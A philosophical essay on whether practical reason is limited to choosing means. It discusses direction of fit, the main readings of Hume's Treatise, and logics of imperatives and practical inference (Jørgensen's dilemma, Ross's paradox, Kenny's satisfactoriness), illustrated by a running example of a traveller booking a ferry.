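# Means-ends reasoning when ends are attitudes: can practical reason be confined to choosing means?

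## Ends, means and attitudes that are neither true nor false

Means-ends reasoning, also called instrumental reasoning, goes from an end, which is something an agent intends or wants to bring about, to the means that would help bring it about. It belongs to practical reason, the capacity to work out what to do, whereas theoretical reason concerns what to believe. Hardly anyone doubts that practical reason includes choosing means, but philosophers have long disputed whether it includes anything more. The dispute matters for ethics because, as Way explains in *Instrumental Rationality*, if practical reason consists only of choosing means, it is rational to act morally only when doing so is a good means to one's ends, and sometimes it seems not to be.

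Suppose Mara intends to be on the island tonight. She believes she will be there only if she now intends to book the last ferry. Being on the island is her end, and booking the ferry and intending to book it are both means to that end. Being on the island need not be her final end, the thing she wants for its own sake. She may be going to see her brother, who lives there.

"Means" covers more than causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts anything that may help bring about the end. Flicking a switch causes a room to be lit, but playing one measure is a means to playing a sonata because it is part of playing it. Vaccination is a means to finishing the school year because it prevents an illness that might interrupt it, and Mara's booking meets a precondition of her crossing. A means also doesn't have to be certain to work. Booking the ferry is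 a means to crossing even if the ferry then breaks down.

Ends can be objects of desire or of intention. Mara might want both to be on the island tonight and to hear a concert in town. One of these desires will go unsatisfied, but having both is not irrational. It would be irrational for her to intend both while believing that she could not do both. Way uses a similar pair, finishing a paper and catching the last showing of a film, to explain why many recent writers tie instrumental rationality primarily to intentions. The older approach starts from desires, and many read expected utility theory, the mathematical account of choice under uncertainty, as a development of it.

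### What can be true when someone intends something

We can separate Mara's intention into an attitude, intending, and a content, that she is on the island tonight. Other people can have different attitudes to the same content. Her brother believes that she is on the island tonight, and her employer, who needs her early tomorrow, fears it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sets out the classical view, on which such a content is a proposition, propositions are the primary bearers of truth, and a belief is true because the proposition believed is true. By midnight it is settled whether the proposition about Mara is true. If she is on the island, the proposition and her brother's belief are both true. She has then carried out her intention, but the intention itself has not become true.

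So a true content is not enough to make an attitude true. Ordinary speech distinguishes the two fairly strictly. *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports* (Grano 2026) discusses a test, proposed by Friederike Moltmann, that uses the word "correct". When we call an assumption correct, we convey that its content is true, but when we call an intention or a request correct, if that makes sense at all, we are not commenting on the truth of its content. Philosophers call a state truth-apt if it can be true or false. Beliefs are truth-apt, but on the usual view intentions, desires and preferences are not, because someone who has one is not thereby claiming that anything is so. Philosophers usually call these "non-cognitive attitudes".

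Some philosophers doubt that intentions have propositions as their contents. People say "I intend to go home", and hardly ever "I intend that I go home", which sounds like a general policy of going home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports an argument from such examples that what one intends is always an action. If so, Mara's intention contains no proposition that could be true or false. Other philosophers treat the "that" form as basic and analyze "I intend to go home" as an intention that one will get home by going there. The intention itself is neither true nor false on either account, but the "that" form makes it easier to compare Mara's intention with her brother's belief.

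Beliefs and intentions differ in where the fault lies when they fail to match the world. In 1957 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases differ from his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they differ from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is at fault when the world differs from it, whereas an intention is merely unfulfilled. At six o'clock Mara is still on the mainland. Anyone who believes that she has arrived should give up the belief on learning this, but Mara knows it and has no ground there for giving up her intention. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, liken intentions to an architect's blueprints and contrast them with sketches of an existing building.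 An intention can be foolish, cruel or impossible to carry out, but on this view it cannot be false.

Turning the picture into a theory has proved hard. Michael Smith tried in 1994 by describing how beliefs and desires behave. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the believer has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to persist and to dispose the person to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply with the example of a driver on a hot road who sees what looks like a puddle but still believes the road is dry, because she takes the appearance for an illusion. The account could add that the belief tends to disappear only when she accepts what she seems to see, but accepting it is believing it, so the account of belief would rely on belief. Some desires don't fit the account either. A fair-weather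 fan, for example, stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing. Sobel and Copp think it does not help much to describe how people should treat beliefs instead of how they do. The rule that one should hold a belief only if its content is true, but may hold a desire whose content is not true, takes for granted the difference between being true and being satisfied.

These objections count against direction of fit as a definition. Sobel and Copp still accept that desires cannot be true or false. But anyone who argues that reason has no authority over ends *because* of their direction of fit is relying on a metaphor, and should expect to have to explain what it means.

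Some philosophers go further and think that intentions are beliefs. According to Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, to intend to do something just is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. The way Mara talks gives them some support. She would naturally announce her intention by saying "I'm going to be on the island tonight", which sounds like a prediction, and it would be odd for her to add that she might not be. If they are right, her intention is true or false. The best-known difficulty for their view is the forgetful person who intends to mail the bills on the way to work but, knowing himself, does not believe that he will. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, holds that whoever intends to do something believes that she will do it, but that the intention is not that belief, even in part. Even if Marušić and Schwenkler are right,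 the puzzle about ends would remain, because the belief they describe gets its rationality from practical reasoning, and we would still want to know how that reasoning works.

### Non-cognitive ends and non-cognitive judgments

The word "non-cognitive" is also used in another claim, which is easy to confuse with the one about ends. Besides intending to go, Mara may judge that it is good to see her brother, or that she ought to go. Expressivists hold that these judgments do not describe facts either. On their view, the judgments express desires, plans or similar attitudes, and are not literally true or false. Realists answer that there are facts about what Mara has reason to do, independent of her deliberations, and that her judgment is true if it gets them right.

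A realist can agree that Mara's *intention* is neither true nor false, since the realist and the expressivist disagree about the judgment. Getting from non-cognitive ends to non-cognitive judgments takes a further premise, and the obvious candidate is that judging an end to be good is enough by itself to move a person towards it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) sets out a puzzle of Smith's with this structure. Moral judgments seem both to express beliefs and to motivate, yet motivation seems to require a desire, which is a different kind of state from a belief. Expressivists deny that moral judgments express beliefs, but a person who doubts that moral judgments motivate on their own need not follow them.

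One reason for that doubt is weakness of will. Mara may judge that she ought to stay and look after a sick friend, but still intend to catch the ferry. Wallace and Kiesewetter argue that expressivists who identify the judgment with the motivating state cannot allow for such cases, and that those who separate the two risk losing their explanation of how judgment engages the will. *Are all normative judgements desire-like?* raises the case of judgments about other people. If Mara judges that a stranger ought to change jobs, she need not be moved to do anything, and her judgment does not look much like a desire.

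Expressivists have replies, and most of them now extend their view well beyond morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* includes judgments of rationality in the view's scope, so "Mara would be irrational not to book" would express an attitude too. Expressivists have worked at length on how ends can then be open to criticism. But the puzzle about Mara's reasoning does not depend on whether they succeed. Someone who is certain that there are objective truths about value still has to explain how reasoning can start from an intention, which is neither true nor false.

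### Coherent agents with terrible ends

Suppose Mara keeps her intention and her belief about the ferry but does not intend to book. Her attitudes no longer cohere, though philosophers dispute the exact wording of the requirement she breaches. We can see this without deciding whether she should go to the island. The question "What would it be rational for her to do?" conflates what would make her attitudes and actions cohere with what she has reason to do.

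An agent's attitudes may cohere even if he has no reason to act on them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality, a madman wants above all to set off a nuclear war, intends to do so, and knows that he will succeed if, and only if, he intends to press a certain button. If he forms that intention, his attitudes cohere, but whether he has any reason to press the button depends on what reasons are. On a desire-based theory, reasons depend on what the agent most strongly desires, so he ought to press it, whereas on a value-based theory they depend on what is worth bringing about, whatever he desires, so presumably he ought not. The same gap can arise when the end is harmless. A woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin is coherent in intending to mix the drink, though if reasons depend on the facts, she has no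 reason to do it.

Stephen Darwall used this distinction in 1983 against a popular argument for the desire-based theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the argument with Jo, a killer who intends to make Jay's death as violent as she can. She believes this requires using a cleaver but does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational. According to the argument, being irrational means failing to respond to one's reasons, so Jo must have a strong reason to use the cleaver, and people's reasons in general must depend on their ends, however vile. Darwall objects to the step from irrationality to reasons, because we can recognise that Jo is incoherent without granting her a reason for anything.

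It takes very little information to judge that someone's attitudes are incoherent. A stranger who has never heard of the island can tell that Mara's attitudes clash just by knowing what they are. Two friends who disagree about whether the trip is worth making can agree that her attitudes clash. But to judge whether she ought to go, anyone would need to know about the weather, the brother, the sick friend and much else.

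It is less settled whether coherence is a standard in its own right. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend a deep distinction between coherence and reasonableness. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny think it is a myth that rationality requires coherence between means and ends as such. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) proposes that coherence may matter only alongside other standards, such as responsiveness to evidence. The sceptics can accept that the madman's attitudes are coherent while denying that rationality requires coherence for its own sake.

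### Three kinds of instrumentalism

Instrumentalism is the view that practical reason extends only to means. Philosophers usually attribute it to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, although how much of it he held is doubtful. Once we distinguish coherence from reasons, instrumentalism divides into claims that one can accept or reject separately.

Instrumentalism about *coherence* is the claim that incoherence about means is the only practical irrationality. Taken strictly, this looks too narrow. Mara would also seem incoherent if she believed that she ought to stay at home but did not intend to, or if she intended to be on the island and at the concert while believing that she could not do both. Way finds it more plausible that practical rationality is coherence in general, with coherence about means as one part of it. Even the strict claim does not settle what anyone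 has reason to do. One could hold that the madman is perfectly rational and that there is overwhelming reason for him not to press the button.

Instrumentalism about *reasons* is the claim that every reason for action is a reason to promote some end, where the end is a state of affairs that someone desires or that is valuable. This excludes a kind of reason many people believe in. Mara, for example, may see going to the island to stand at her father's grave as a way of honouring him, whether or not the visit brings anything about. The claim does not specify which ends supply reasons. A desire-based theorist holds that the agent's desires determine this. But someone who thinks that suffering is bad, whatever anyone wants, can hold that every reason is a reason to reduce suffering. That person would be an instrumentalist about reasons and could still condemn the madman's end outright.

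Instrumentalism about *deliberation* is the claim that all deliberation is about means and never includes serious reflection on which final ends are worth pursuing. Desire-based theorists are more or less committed to it, since they think that what one in fact wants settles which final ends one has reason to pursue. The person who thinks suffering is bad in itself must reject it, because she reached her view by thinking about what is valuable. Instrumentalism about deliberation differs from the claim that nobody can be criticised for their ends. Even on a desire-based theory, a man whose strongest desire is for health can be criticised if he intends, out of habit, to smoke. It therefore remains open on what grounds one can criticise an end, and whether any of those grounds apply to the strongest desires themselves.

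Neo-Humean instrumentalism, probably the most familiar form of the view, combines the claims about reasons and deliberation and adds that reasons begin with what the agent happens to desire or value and pass from there to the means. This is harder to reconcile with a requirement of coherence than one might expect, because if everyone ought to be coherent about means, whatever they desire, then at least one requirement does not depend on desires. Way thinks this argument is a little quick, since the requirement might rest on some desire that every rational agent shares, but he adds that showing there is such a desire would take considerable argument.

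## What Hume argued about reason, ends and means

Hume made his case in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Later philosophers quote mostly from two of its sections. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume sets out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act or oppose a passion in directing the will. In a later section, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he restates part of the argument and applies it to morality. Hume's "passions" include desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger and fear. A volition is an act of will, such as Mara's decision to book the ferry.

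### Why reasoning alone moves nobody

Hume argued that there are only two kinds of reasoning. One compares ideas, as in mathematics, and the other works out from experience what causes what. Neither can move anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts, so the arithmetic affects his conduct only by telling him about causes and effects. Causal reasoning matters to Mara because she expects pleasure from visiting her brother on the island, and so is drawn to whatever she finds will get her there, including the ferry. If she had discovered a bridge, she would have driven. But if she cared about neither the island nor the ferry, knowing that the ferry goes to the island would make no difference to her.

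Hume concludes that reason cannot hold back a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can resist an impulse, and if reason could produce one, it could also move us by itself. So reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". When people seem to feel reason struggling against passion, Hume thinks a calm passion is struggling against a violent one. Calm passions, which for Hume include kindness to children and the love of life, disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason.

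Critics object that Hume's opening division of reasoning into two kinds begs the question, since anyone who believes in practical reasoning will call it a third kind. *Hume's better argument for motivational skepticism* rests the case instead on the point about contrary impulses, but an opponent can reply that the judgment that one ought to do something itself supplies an impulse. Both arguments are about what moves people. Someone whom no reasoning could move might still be making a mistake in not being moved, and Hume needs a different argument to rule that out.

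### Passions copy nothing

Philosophers call this further argument the argument from representation. In the fuller version, from the later section, it has four steps:

1. Reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood.
2. Only what can agree or disagree with the relations between ideas, or with matters of fact, can be true or false.
3. Passions, volitions and actions cannot agree or disagree with anything in this way, because they are complete in themselves and are not copies of anything.
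4. So they cannot be true or false, and they can be neither contrary to reason nor in conformity with it.

The third step is hard to accept as Hume states it. People are angry *with* someone and *about* something, yet Hume writes that his anger no more refers to another object than does his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, traces this claim to Hume's theory of mental content, on which an idea represents a thing by resembling it, as a picture does. Believing in a golden mountain and merely imagining one involve the same picture. They can differ only in the picture's brightness, which Hume calls vivacity, because any other change would alter what it depicts. Making a belief more vivid never turns it into a desire, so Hume had to treat desires as something other than pictures. He later withdrew the claim that ideas of the same object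 differ only in vivacity, and Millgram concludes that philosophers who reject Hume's theory of content cannot use the argument that depends on it.

They can instead rely on the distinction between an attitude and its content. Mara's intention has a content but is itself neither true nor false, so if reason applies only to what can be true or false, it doesn't apply to her intention.

With this repair, the modern version leaves more room to criticize attitudes than Hume's own does, unless the first step excludes such criticism. If passions have no content, two of them can conflict only as forces do, by pushing in different directions. But if intentions have contents, we can call Mara's intentions to be on the island and at the concert inconsistent when their contents cannot both be true, without calling either intention false. Hume says little to support the first step, and Millgram asks why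 anyone who thinks reasoning can arrive at a new intention should grant it.

### Two senses of "unreasonable"

Hume allows that fears, desires and other passions can be called unreasonable in two senses. A passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when Mara dreads the crossing because she wrongly thinks a storm is coming. Or someone acting on the passion may choose means that will not achieve the end, through a mistake about causes and effects, as when she buys a ticket for a boat to a different island. In both cases only the belief can disagree with the facts, so Hume places the fault there. He says it is "not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment".

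Correcting the belief is usually enough to remove the passion. Hume wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and he stops wanting it once someone convinces him that it isn't. In the later section, he describes a man who mistakenly thinks a distant fruit is delicious and then chooses the wrong way to reach it. Hume counts these as two errors and insists that no third kind can enter into our reasoning about actions.

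For Hume, a passion free of both errors is not contrary to reason. His most notorious examples are preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, and choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. He says the same of preferring what one admits is one's lesser good, because a small good can arouse the stronger desire, just as a well-placed one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds. He holds that actions can be laudable or blameable but not reasonable or unreasonable, so he could condemn the madman who wants a nuclear war without calling him irrational.

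### The choice of means is exempt too

Hume's argument covers all volitions, so it applies to willing a means as well as willing an end, though most readers remember these examples as being about ends. In the case where Mara intends to go but does not intend to book, her beliefs are true. By the fourth step, her intention to go cannot be contrary to reason, and her failure to form the second intention involves no falsehood either, so there is nothing for reason to correct. If she had booked, that would not have conformed to reason, since the fourth step rules out praise as well as criticism.

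Hume writes that his willing of means is "only secondary", because it depends on his belief that they will produce the end, and that when he discovers the belief to be false, the means "must become indifferent" to him. This "must" seems to describe how minds work, since he has just said that our passions yield to reason "without any opposition" the moment we see the mistake. If it does state a requirement, then Hume has a norm about means, but that norm would only require people to drop useless means. It would not require Mara to adopt a necessary one.

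### Was Hume a sceptic about practical reason?

If Hume accepted this consequence, he was not an instrumentalist, because he did not think there was practical reasoning even about means. Kong (2013), in *Hume and practical reason*, describes this sceptical reading as increasingly common and names Jean Hampton, Millgram and Christine Korsgaard as proponents. The three rely on different evidence.

Millgram thinks both arguments are valid only if they conclude that no reasoning ends in a desire or an intention, so the remark about slavery must mean that too. The image of reason as a slave fits this reading better than the usual instrumentalist one, on which reason produces a further desire, for the means, that the passions must adopt on pain of irrationality. As Millgram puts it, "the slave does not issue commands to its masters". Suppose someone wants a persimmon, works out that there is one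 on top of the refrigerator, has no competing desire, and still does not come to want to fetch it. On Millgram's reading, Hume would find nothing irrational in that, although our desires usually do respond to such discoveries.

Those who read Hume as an instrumentalist point to the word "alone" in his claim that "reason alone" produces no action, and suggest that reason does produce action when a desire is added. Millgram answers that nearly all reasoning needs premises, so if the desire were simply a premise, Hume would have shown nothing peculiar to practical matters. Millgram thinks Hume means that reasoning stops at a belief, and that whatever happens between the belief and the passion is not reasoning.

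Hampton's evidence is Hume's remark about preferring one's acknowledged lesser good. According to Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, Hampton takes the "greater good" to be the means to the end one prefers more, so that Hume is explicitly saying it is not contrary to reason to neglect the means. Finlay considers this reading uncharitable because it makes Hume contradict himself about whether people can fail to take the means to their ends. The remark is also weak evidence on its own, since it reads just as naturally as a claim about ends, namely that someone may care more for a small pleasure than for a large one.

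In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) argues that philosophers in Hume's tradition cannot explain how a principle about means could guide anyone. In a passage quoted in Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* (2012), she says that Hume identifies a person's end with what he wants most, and that Hume seems to judge what the person wants most by what he does. If so, nobody could be shown to neglect the means to an end. In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) doubts that Hume held this view, because Hume's second sense of "unreasonable" involves choosing means insufficient for the end. If a man's ends were whatever his conduct achieved, he could not choose the wrong means to them. That seems right, and it counts against Korsgaard's route to the sceptical reading. It does not count against Millgram's route, because the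 man Hume describes is mistaken about the means, while the persimmon-lover knows what they are.

The case against the sceptical reading draws largely on the rest of Hume's work. Kong warns that a sceptical Hume could not justify his own account of political justice. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) acknowledges that people commonly take the slavery passage to mean that reason is completely powerless, but maintains that Hume was neither a moral sceptic nor an irrationalist. Persu, in *Instrumental Rationality and Skepticism*, examines the dispute through Hampton's essay and Kieran Setiya's "Hume on Practical Reason". Even Millgram finds a distinctly instrumentalist argument in Hume's later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, and suggests that Hume may have made room for reasoning about means once he changed his mind about vivacity.

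Much of this evidence is compatible with the sceptical reading of the *Treatise*. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Hume on Motivation and Virtue* explains that when Hume calls reason inert, he means that no process of reasoning ends in a new passion, volition or action. The beliefs that reasoning produces can still move people. On the sceptical reading, Hume can therefore accept that people plan, learn from experience and act on what they learn, and he can call some of them foolish. He only has to deny that foolish people whose beliefs are sound have reasoned badly. The argument of the *Treatise*, taken strictly, commits him to that denial, whatever he thought later.

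### The hotel guest and the traveller

Two cases challenge this position. In the first, a hotel is on fire and one guest wants to live. He knows that he can get out only by jumping from the window, which is low enough to be safe, but he sits on his bed singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief about the fire, the window or what will happen to him, yet he seems about as irrational as anyone could be.

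A traveller is trying to reach a village before dark. She takes the left fork because her map and a signpost both point to it. But the map is out of date, someone has turned the signpost round, and the road leads to a quarry. She is unreasonable in Hume's second sense, because she has a false belief and has chosen means insufficient for her end, but she has done nothing irrational.

A Humean can answer the case of the traveller fairly easily. Hume says that a person who makes such a mistake is "more to be lamented than blam'd", and that calling the action unreasonable is a figurative and improper way of speaking. The traveller's belief is false, and the Humean need not accuse her of anything worse.

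A drawback of this answer is that Hume's "unreasonable" does not mean what we usually mean by "irrational". Broome argues in *Practical reason: rationality or normativity but not both* that how rational someone is depends only on her mind. He imagines a person who fills in the forms to insure her house but misses a clause in the small print that excludes roofs like hers. If she never finds out, she is exactly as rational as she would have been with a different roof. Likewise, our traveller is just as rational as one with the same evidence whose road does lead to the village.

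A later Humean could therefore replace "false" with "unsupported by the evidence". The traveller would then not count as unreasonable, but someone who picks the right road through wishful thinking would. The change would not help with the hotel guest, whose beliefs are both true and well supported.

One might say that he can't really have wanted to live, and Finlay defends Hume with a careful version of this reply. He thinks no norm requires us to take the means to our ends, because a norm must be something we could break. To intend an end, he argues, is to intend to act to bring it about, and to intend whatever means are necessary for it is the same intention under another description. An obvious objection is that people don't intend everything they know they are doing. Someone who turns on a light to avoid treading on a kitten may know that this will also startle the fish, without intending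 to startle them. Finlay answers that startling the fish doesn't help her see the kitten, whereas turning on the light does. As long as she believes the light is necessary, aiming to see the kitten involves aiming to turn on the light. A person who does not intend the means he believes necessary has therefore stopped intending the end, though he may still wish for it.

Finlay's main example is a smoker who has resolved to quit. Smoking one more cigarette today need not conflict with his end, because he can still quit tomorrow. The hotel guest can likewise finish the verse and still have time to jump. But if he is still singing when his last chance to jump arrives, Finlay has to say that he no longer intends to survive. That is believable of someone overwhelmed by terror, but less so of a calm man who has no other end that matters to him as much and who would tell anyone who asked that he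 was going to get out. Finlay could say that such a man is deceiving himself, but the main reason to think so is the theory that this diagnosis is meant to defend. Even if the guest has dropped his intention, he still wants to live more than he wants to sing. Dropping the intention just for a song seems to be a fault in itself, but Finlay has no norm that it breaks, because he holds that desires alone do not require us to do anything.

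Hume could also criticise the guest's character. He praises "strength of mind", by which he means the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones, and the love of life is a calm passion. *Hume and humeans on practical reason* distinguishes Humeans who offer a theory of reasons for action from those who defend the value of having a certain practical character. A Humean of the second kind could say that a tendency to take the means to one's ends is a good trait, because it is so useful to the person who has it, and that the guest lacks it. This explains why we would not want to be like him. But we might equally not want to be like someone who cared little for his own life, and that person's inaction would at least make sense given what he cared about. The guest's conduct doesn't make sense even in that way, and a Humean has to go beyond the *Treatise* to call this a failure of rationality.

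### What a Humean has to add

The missing element is a standard for attitudes taken together, which people can fail to meet even when all their beliefs are true. Broome states one in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*. If we intend an end and believe some means is necessary to it, rationality requires that we intend the means. He adds that even a sceptic such as Raz agrees that a person who fails to do so is irrational. Broome's essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* describes a position that allows such standards. Extreme and moderate Humeans agree that no single preference can be irrational, but the moderate adds that some patterns of preference are. A moderate who extends this view to intentions and beliefs can count the hotel guest's combination of them as irrational.

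She must also allow that people can break the standard. If people always do what they expect will best satisfy their desires, and this is also the rational thing to do, nobody can act irrationally. Sinhababu accepts that Humeans must avoid this result, and proposes that their theory of action should be about the force with which desires move someone at the moment of acting. That force can then differ from the weight a desire has in the Humean theory of rationality.

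More seriously, the moderate Humean has to give up the first step of Hume's argument from representation. If reason is only the discovery of truth and falsehood, no combination of true beliefs and intentions can be contrary to it, because intentions are neither true nor false. Even giving up that step may not be enough, since *Hume and instrumental reason* argues that Hume's case against every kind of practical reason can be rebuilt from the core assumptions of modern instrumentalism. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, calls Humean theories of practical rationality descendants of Hume's theory, but says that Hume himself seems to have had no theory that deserves the name. If these Humean theories accept a norm about means, they can no longer exempt ends from criticism merely because ends are neither true nor false. Mara's intention to book the ferry is also neither true nor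 false, yet on these theories reason can require her to have it.

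## How reasoning can be valid when an end is not a claim

If reason can require Mara to intend to book the ferry, there should be some reasoning that would lead her to that intention. She might say to herself, "I'm going to be on the island tonight. I'll be there only if I book the last ferry. So I'll book it." This looks like modus ponens, the inference from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Modus ponens is valid because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But Mara's first and last sentences express intentions, which are neither true nor false, so it is unclear what could make her reasoning valid.

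### Jørgensen's dilemma

Jørgen Jørgensen raised the same difficulty about commands. "Keep this promise" seems to follow from "Keep your promises" and "This is a promise of yours", although only "This is a promise of yours" can be true or false. Jørgensen (1937), in *Imperatives and logic*, counted even the expression of a wish that something be done as an imperative, so his puzzle readily extends to ends. Alf Ross named it Jørgensen's dilemma. As Ross (1968) presents it in *Directives and Norms*, the usual definition says that a sentence follows from others if it must be true when they are, which rules out commands as premises. Yet people seem to reason from commands all the time, using "all", "or" and "not" much as they do in reasoning about facts.

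Ingemar Hedenius, a Swedish philosopher, kept the definition and tried to explain the observation away. Suppose someone gives a porter the order "Take all the boxes to the station". Hedenius thought that the porter reasons about the fact that he has received this order. He thinks that someone has ordered him to take all the boxes and that this is one of the boxes, so someone has ordered him to take this one. All three statements are true or false. Ross objects that the first order is one historical fact and an order about this particular box would be another. The first guarantees the second only if an order about all the boxes already implies an order about each of them, which is the inference Hedenius wanted to do without.

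Hedenius's approach works even less well for intentions. It can be true that Mara intends to be on the island and believes she must book, but false that she intends to book. The Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström concluded from cases like this that it is meaningless to apply notions such as entailment to intentions. Broad (1951) illustrates Hägerström's view with a man who intends to accept an invitation and knows that he can do so only by writing a letter, but feels no impulse to sit down and write. But people also fail to believe things that follow from what they believe, and we do not conclude that entailment does not apply to beliefs. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, finds in Elizabeth Anscombe's work the general point that logic cannot force anyone to believe the consequences of his beliefs, or to take the means to his ends. Whether people who fail to do so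 break some requirement is a separate question.

### Preserving satisfaction

Jørgensen suggested dividing a command into two factors, its content and someone's wanting or ordering it. "Close the door" has the same content as "You are going to close the door." R. M. Hare later developed a similar idea, that logical relations hold between contents whether we state or command them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* calls this the "dictive indifference" of logic.

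We then need something to take the place of truth, and satisfaction is an obvious candidate. Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey developed a logic of satisfaction in *On the Logic of Imperatives*, submitted for publication in 1938. They considered only what they called "fiats", such as "Let there be light!", which do not indicate who is to carry them out. Events satisfy a fiat if they make its content true. One fiat follows from another if nothing could satisfy the second without satisfying the first. Jørgensen had doubted that imperatives needed a special logic, but Hofstadter and McKinsey thought he had overlooked complex commands such as "Close the door, and open the window!"

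This gives the right result for Mara. Given her belief about the ferry, nothing could satisfy "Let me be on the island tonight" without satisfying "Let me book the last ferry", so the second follows from the first. But "Post the letter or burn it!" also follows from "Post the letter!", because anyone who posts the letter satisfies both. Ross pointed this out in 1941 and thought it obvious that nobody may draw such an inference. Philosophers now call this problem Ross's paradox.

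The trouble is easiest to see with "ought". In *Alf Ross' paradox*, Persson starts from two principles. The first is that if you ought to do one thing, and would necessarily do a second thing in doing it, you ought to do the second. The other is that if you ought to do one of two things, and do not do the first, you ought to do the second. Suppose you ought to post a letter. By the first principle, you ought to post it or burn it. If you don't post it, then by the second principle you ought to burn it. In *Alf Ross igen*, Danielsson (2008) thinks that without the first principle, little would remain of the logic of obligation that G. H. von Wright proposed in 1951. He suggests that this may be why so many people have worked so hard to make the inference seem less strange.

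One defence of inferring "Post it or burn it" from "Post it" is that the derived order is weaker than the original. Someone who burns the letter carries out the derived order but still disobeys the original. This is correct about what satisfies each order, but it does not make the inference a good way of working out what to do. Suppose Mara wants to reach an island and thinks, "I'll book the ferry, so I'll book it or ring my brother to cancel." She has replaced a plan that would help her get there with one she could carry out by staying at home. Even when the added option is harmless, adding it does not help anyone decide what to do. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004) gives the example of someone who intends to go to Paris by train and concludes that he will go by train or plane. It would be very hard to present this as practical reasoning.

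Satisfaction also doesn't distinguish means from side effects. Mara's employer is sure to be annoyed if she is on the island tonight. So "Let my employer be annoyed" follows from her end just as "Let me book the ferry" does, but she has no reason to make the annoyance one of her aims.

We also often choose means that are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that on another day Mara could cross by ferry or water taxi, and she takes the taxi. "Let me take the taxi" does not follow from her end, because the ferry would also satisfy it. One could object that she must have wanted to cross as pleasantly as possible, for which the taxi was necessary, but Small, following Anscombe, replies that she may have had no such end until she chose. If she had taken the ferry because it was cheaper, she would not have given up any end she already had.

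### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

In 1966 the British philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed that the rules of practical reasoning should preserve what he called satisfactoriness, meaning that they should never take us from a plan that will satisfy our desires to one that won't. The resulting logic reverses the direction of ordinary inference. Whenever A entails B, we may go from "Let it be that B" to "Let it be that A". "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so a person who wants to hug someone may settle on hugging Fred. Beliefs can serve as extra premises. Suppose Mara wants to be on the island and believes that taking the water taxi will get her there. Given that belief, "Mara takes the water taxi" entails "Mara will be on the island", so she may go from the end of being on the island to taking the taxi.

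Ross's paradox disappears, because "I post the letter or burn it" does not entail "I post the letter". But reversing the direction of inference creates new difficulties. Exactly one of the two logics allows each of these steps:

| Step | Preserving satisfaction | Preserving satisfactoriness |
|---|---|---|
| From "be on the island" to "book the ferry", when booking is necessary but not enough | Yes | No |
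| From "be on the island" to "take the water taxi", when the ferry would do as well | No | Yes |
| From "book the ferry" to "book the ferry or cancel the visit" | Yes | No |
| From "book the ferry" to "book the ferry and sink the water taxi" | No | Yes |

Kenny replied that if Mara minds sinking the water taxi, then keeping it afloat is among her ends, and a plan that includes sinking it would not satisfy them all. He also claimed only that she *may* add to her plan in this way, not that she must. Anscombe accepted that doing two things is often a way of doing one of them, but still thought that allowing arbitrary additions showed that something was wrong with the view. This seems right. Even if Mara doesn't care what happens to the water taxi, sinking it does nothing to get her a place on the ferry, so she could not decide to sink it *in order to* get one. Kenny came to agree that his logic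 needed supplementing before it could apply to action. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* quotes him as saying that without the supplement it would be "a wish-fulfilment logic ensnaring Midases and useful only to fairy godmothers".

Anscombe also found it comical that Kenny's logic excluded necessary means. Kenny's defence was that a plan consisting only of a necessary means would not succeed. If Mara only books, for example, she will not get across. Small accepts this but thinks we can still allow inferences to necessary means. Mara may infer that she will book so long as she also infers that she will do the other things that, together with booking, will get her across, such as turning up at the harbour. She need not have worked them all out yet, provided she can reasonably expect to find and do them when the time comes.

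Small's proposal excludes the employer's annoyance, which does nothing to get Mara to the island. But it does so by giving the *necessity* of booking no role in the inference. It explains why Mara may book as part of a plan for reaching the island, but not what is wrong with her if she settles on no plan at all while still intending to be there.

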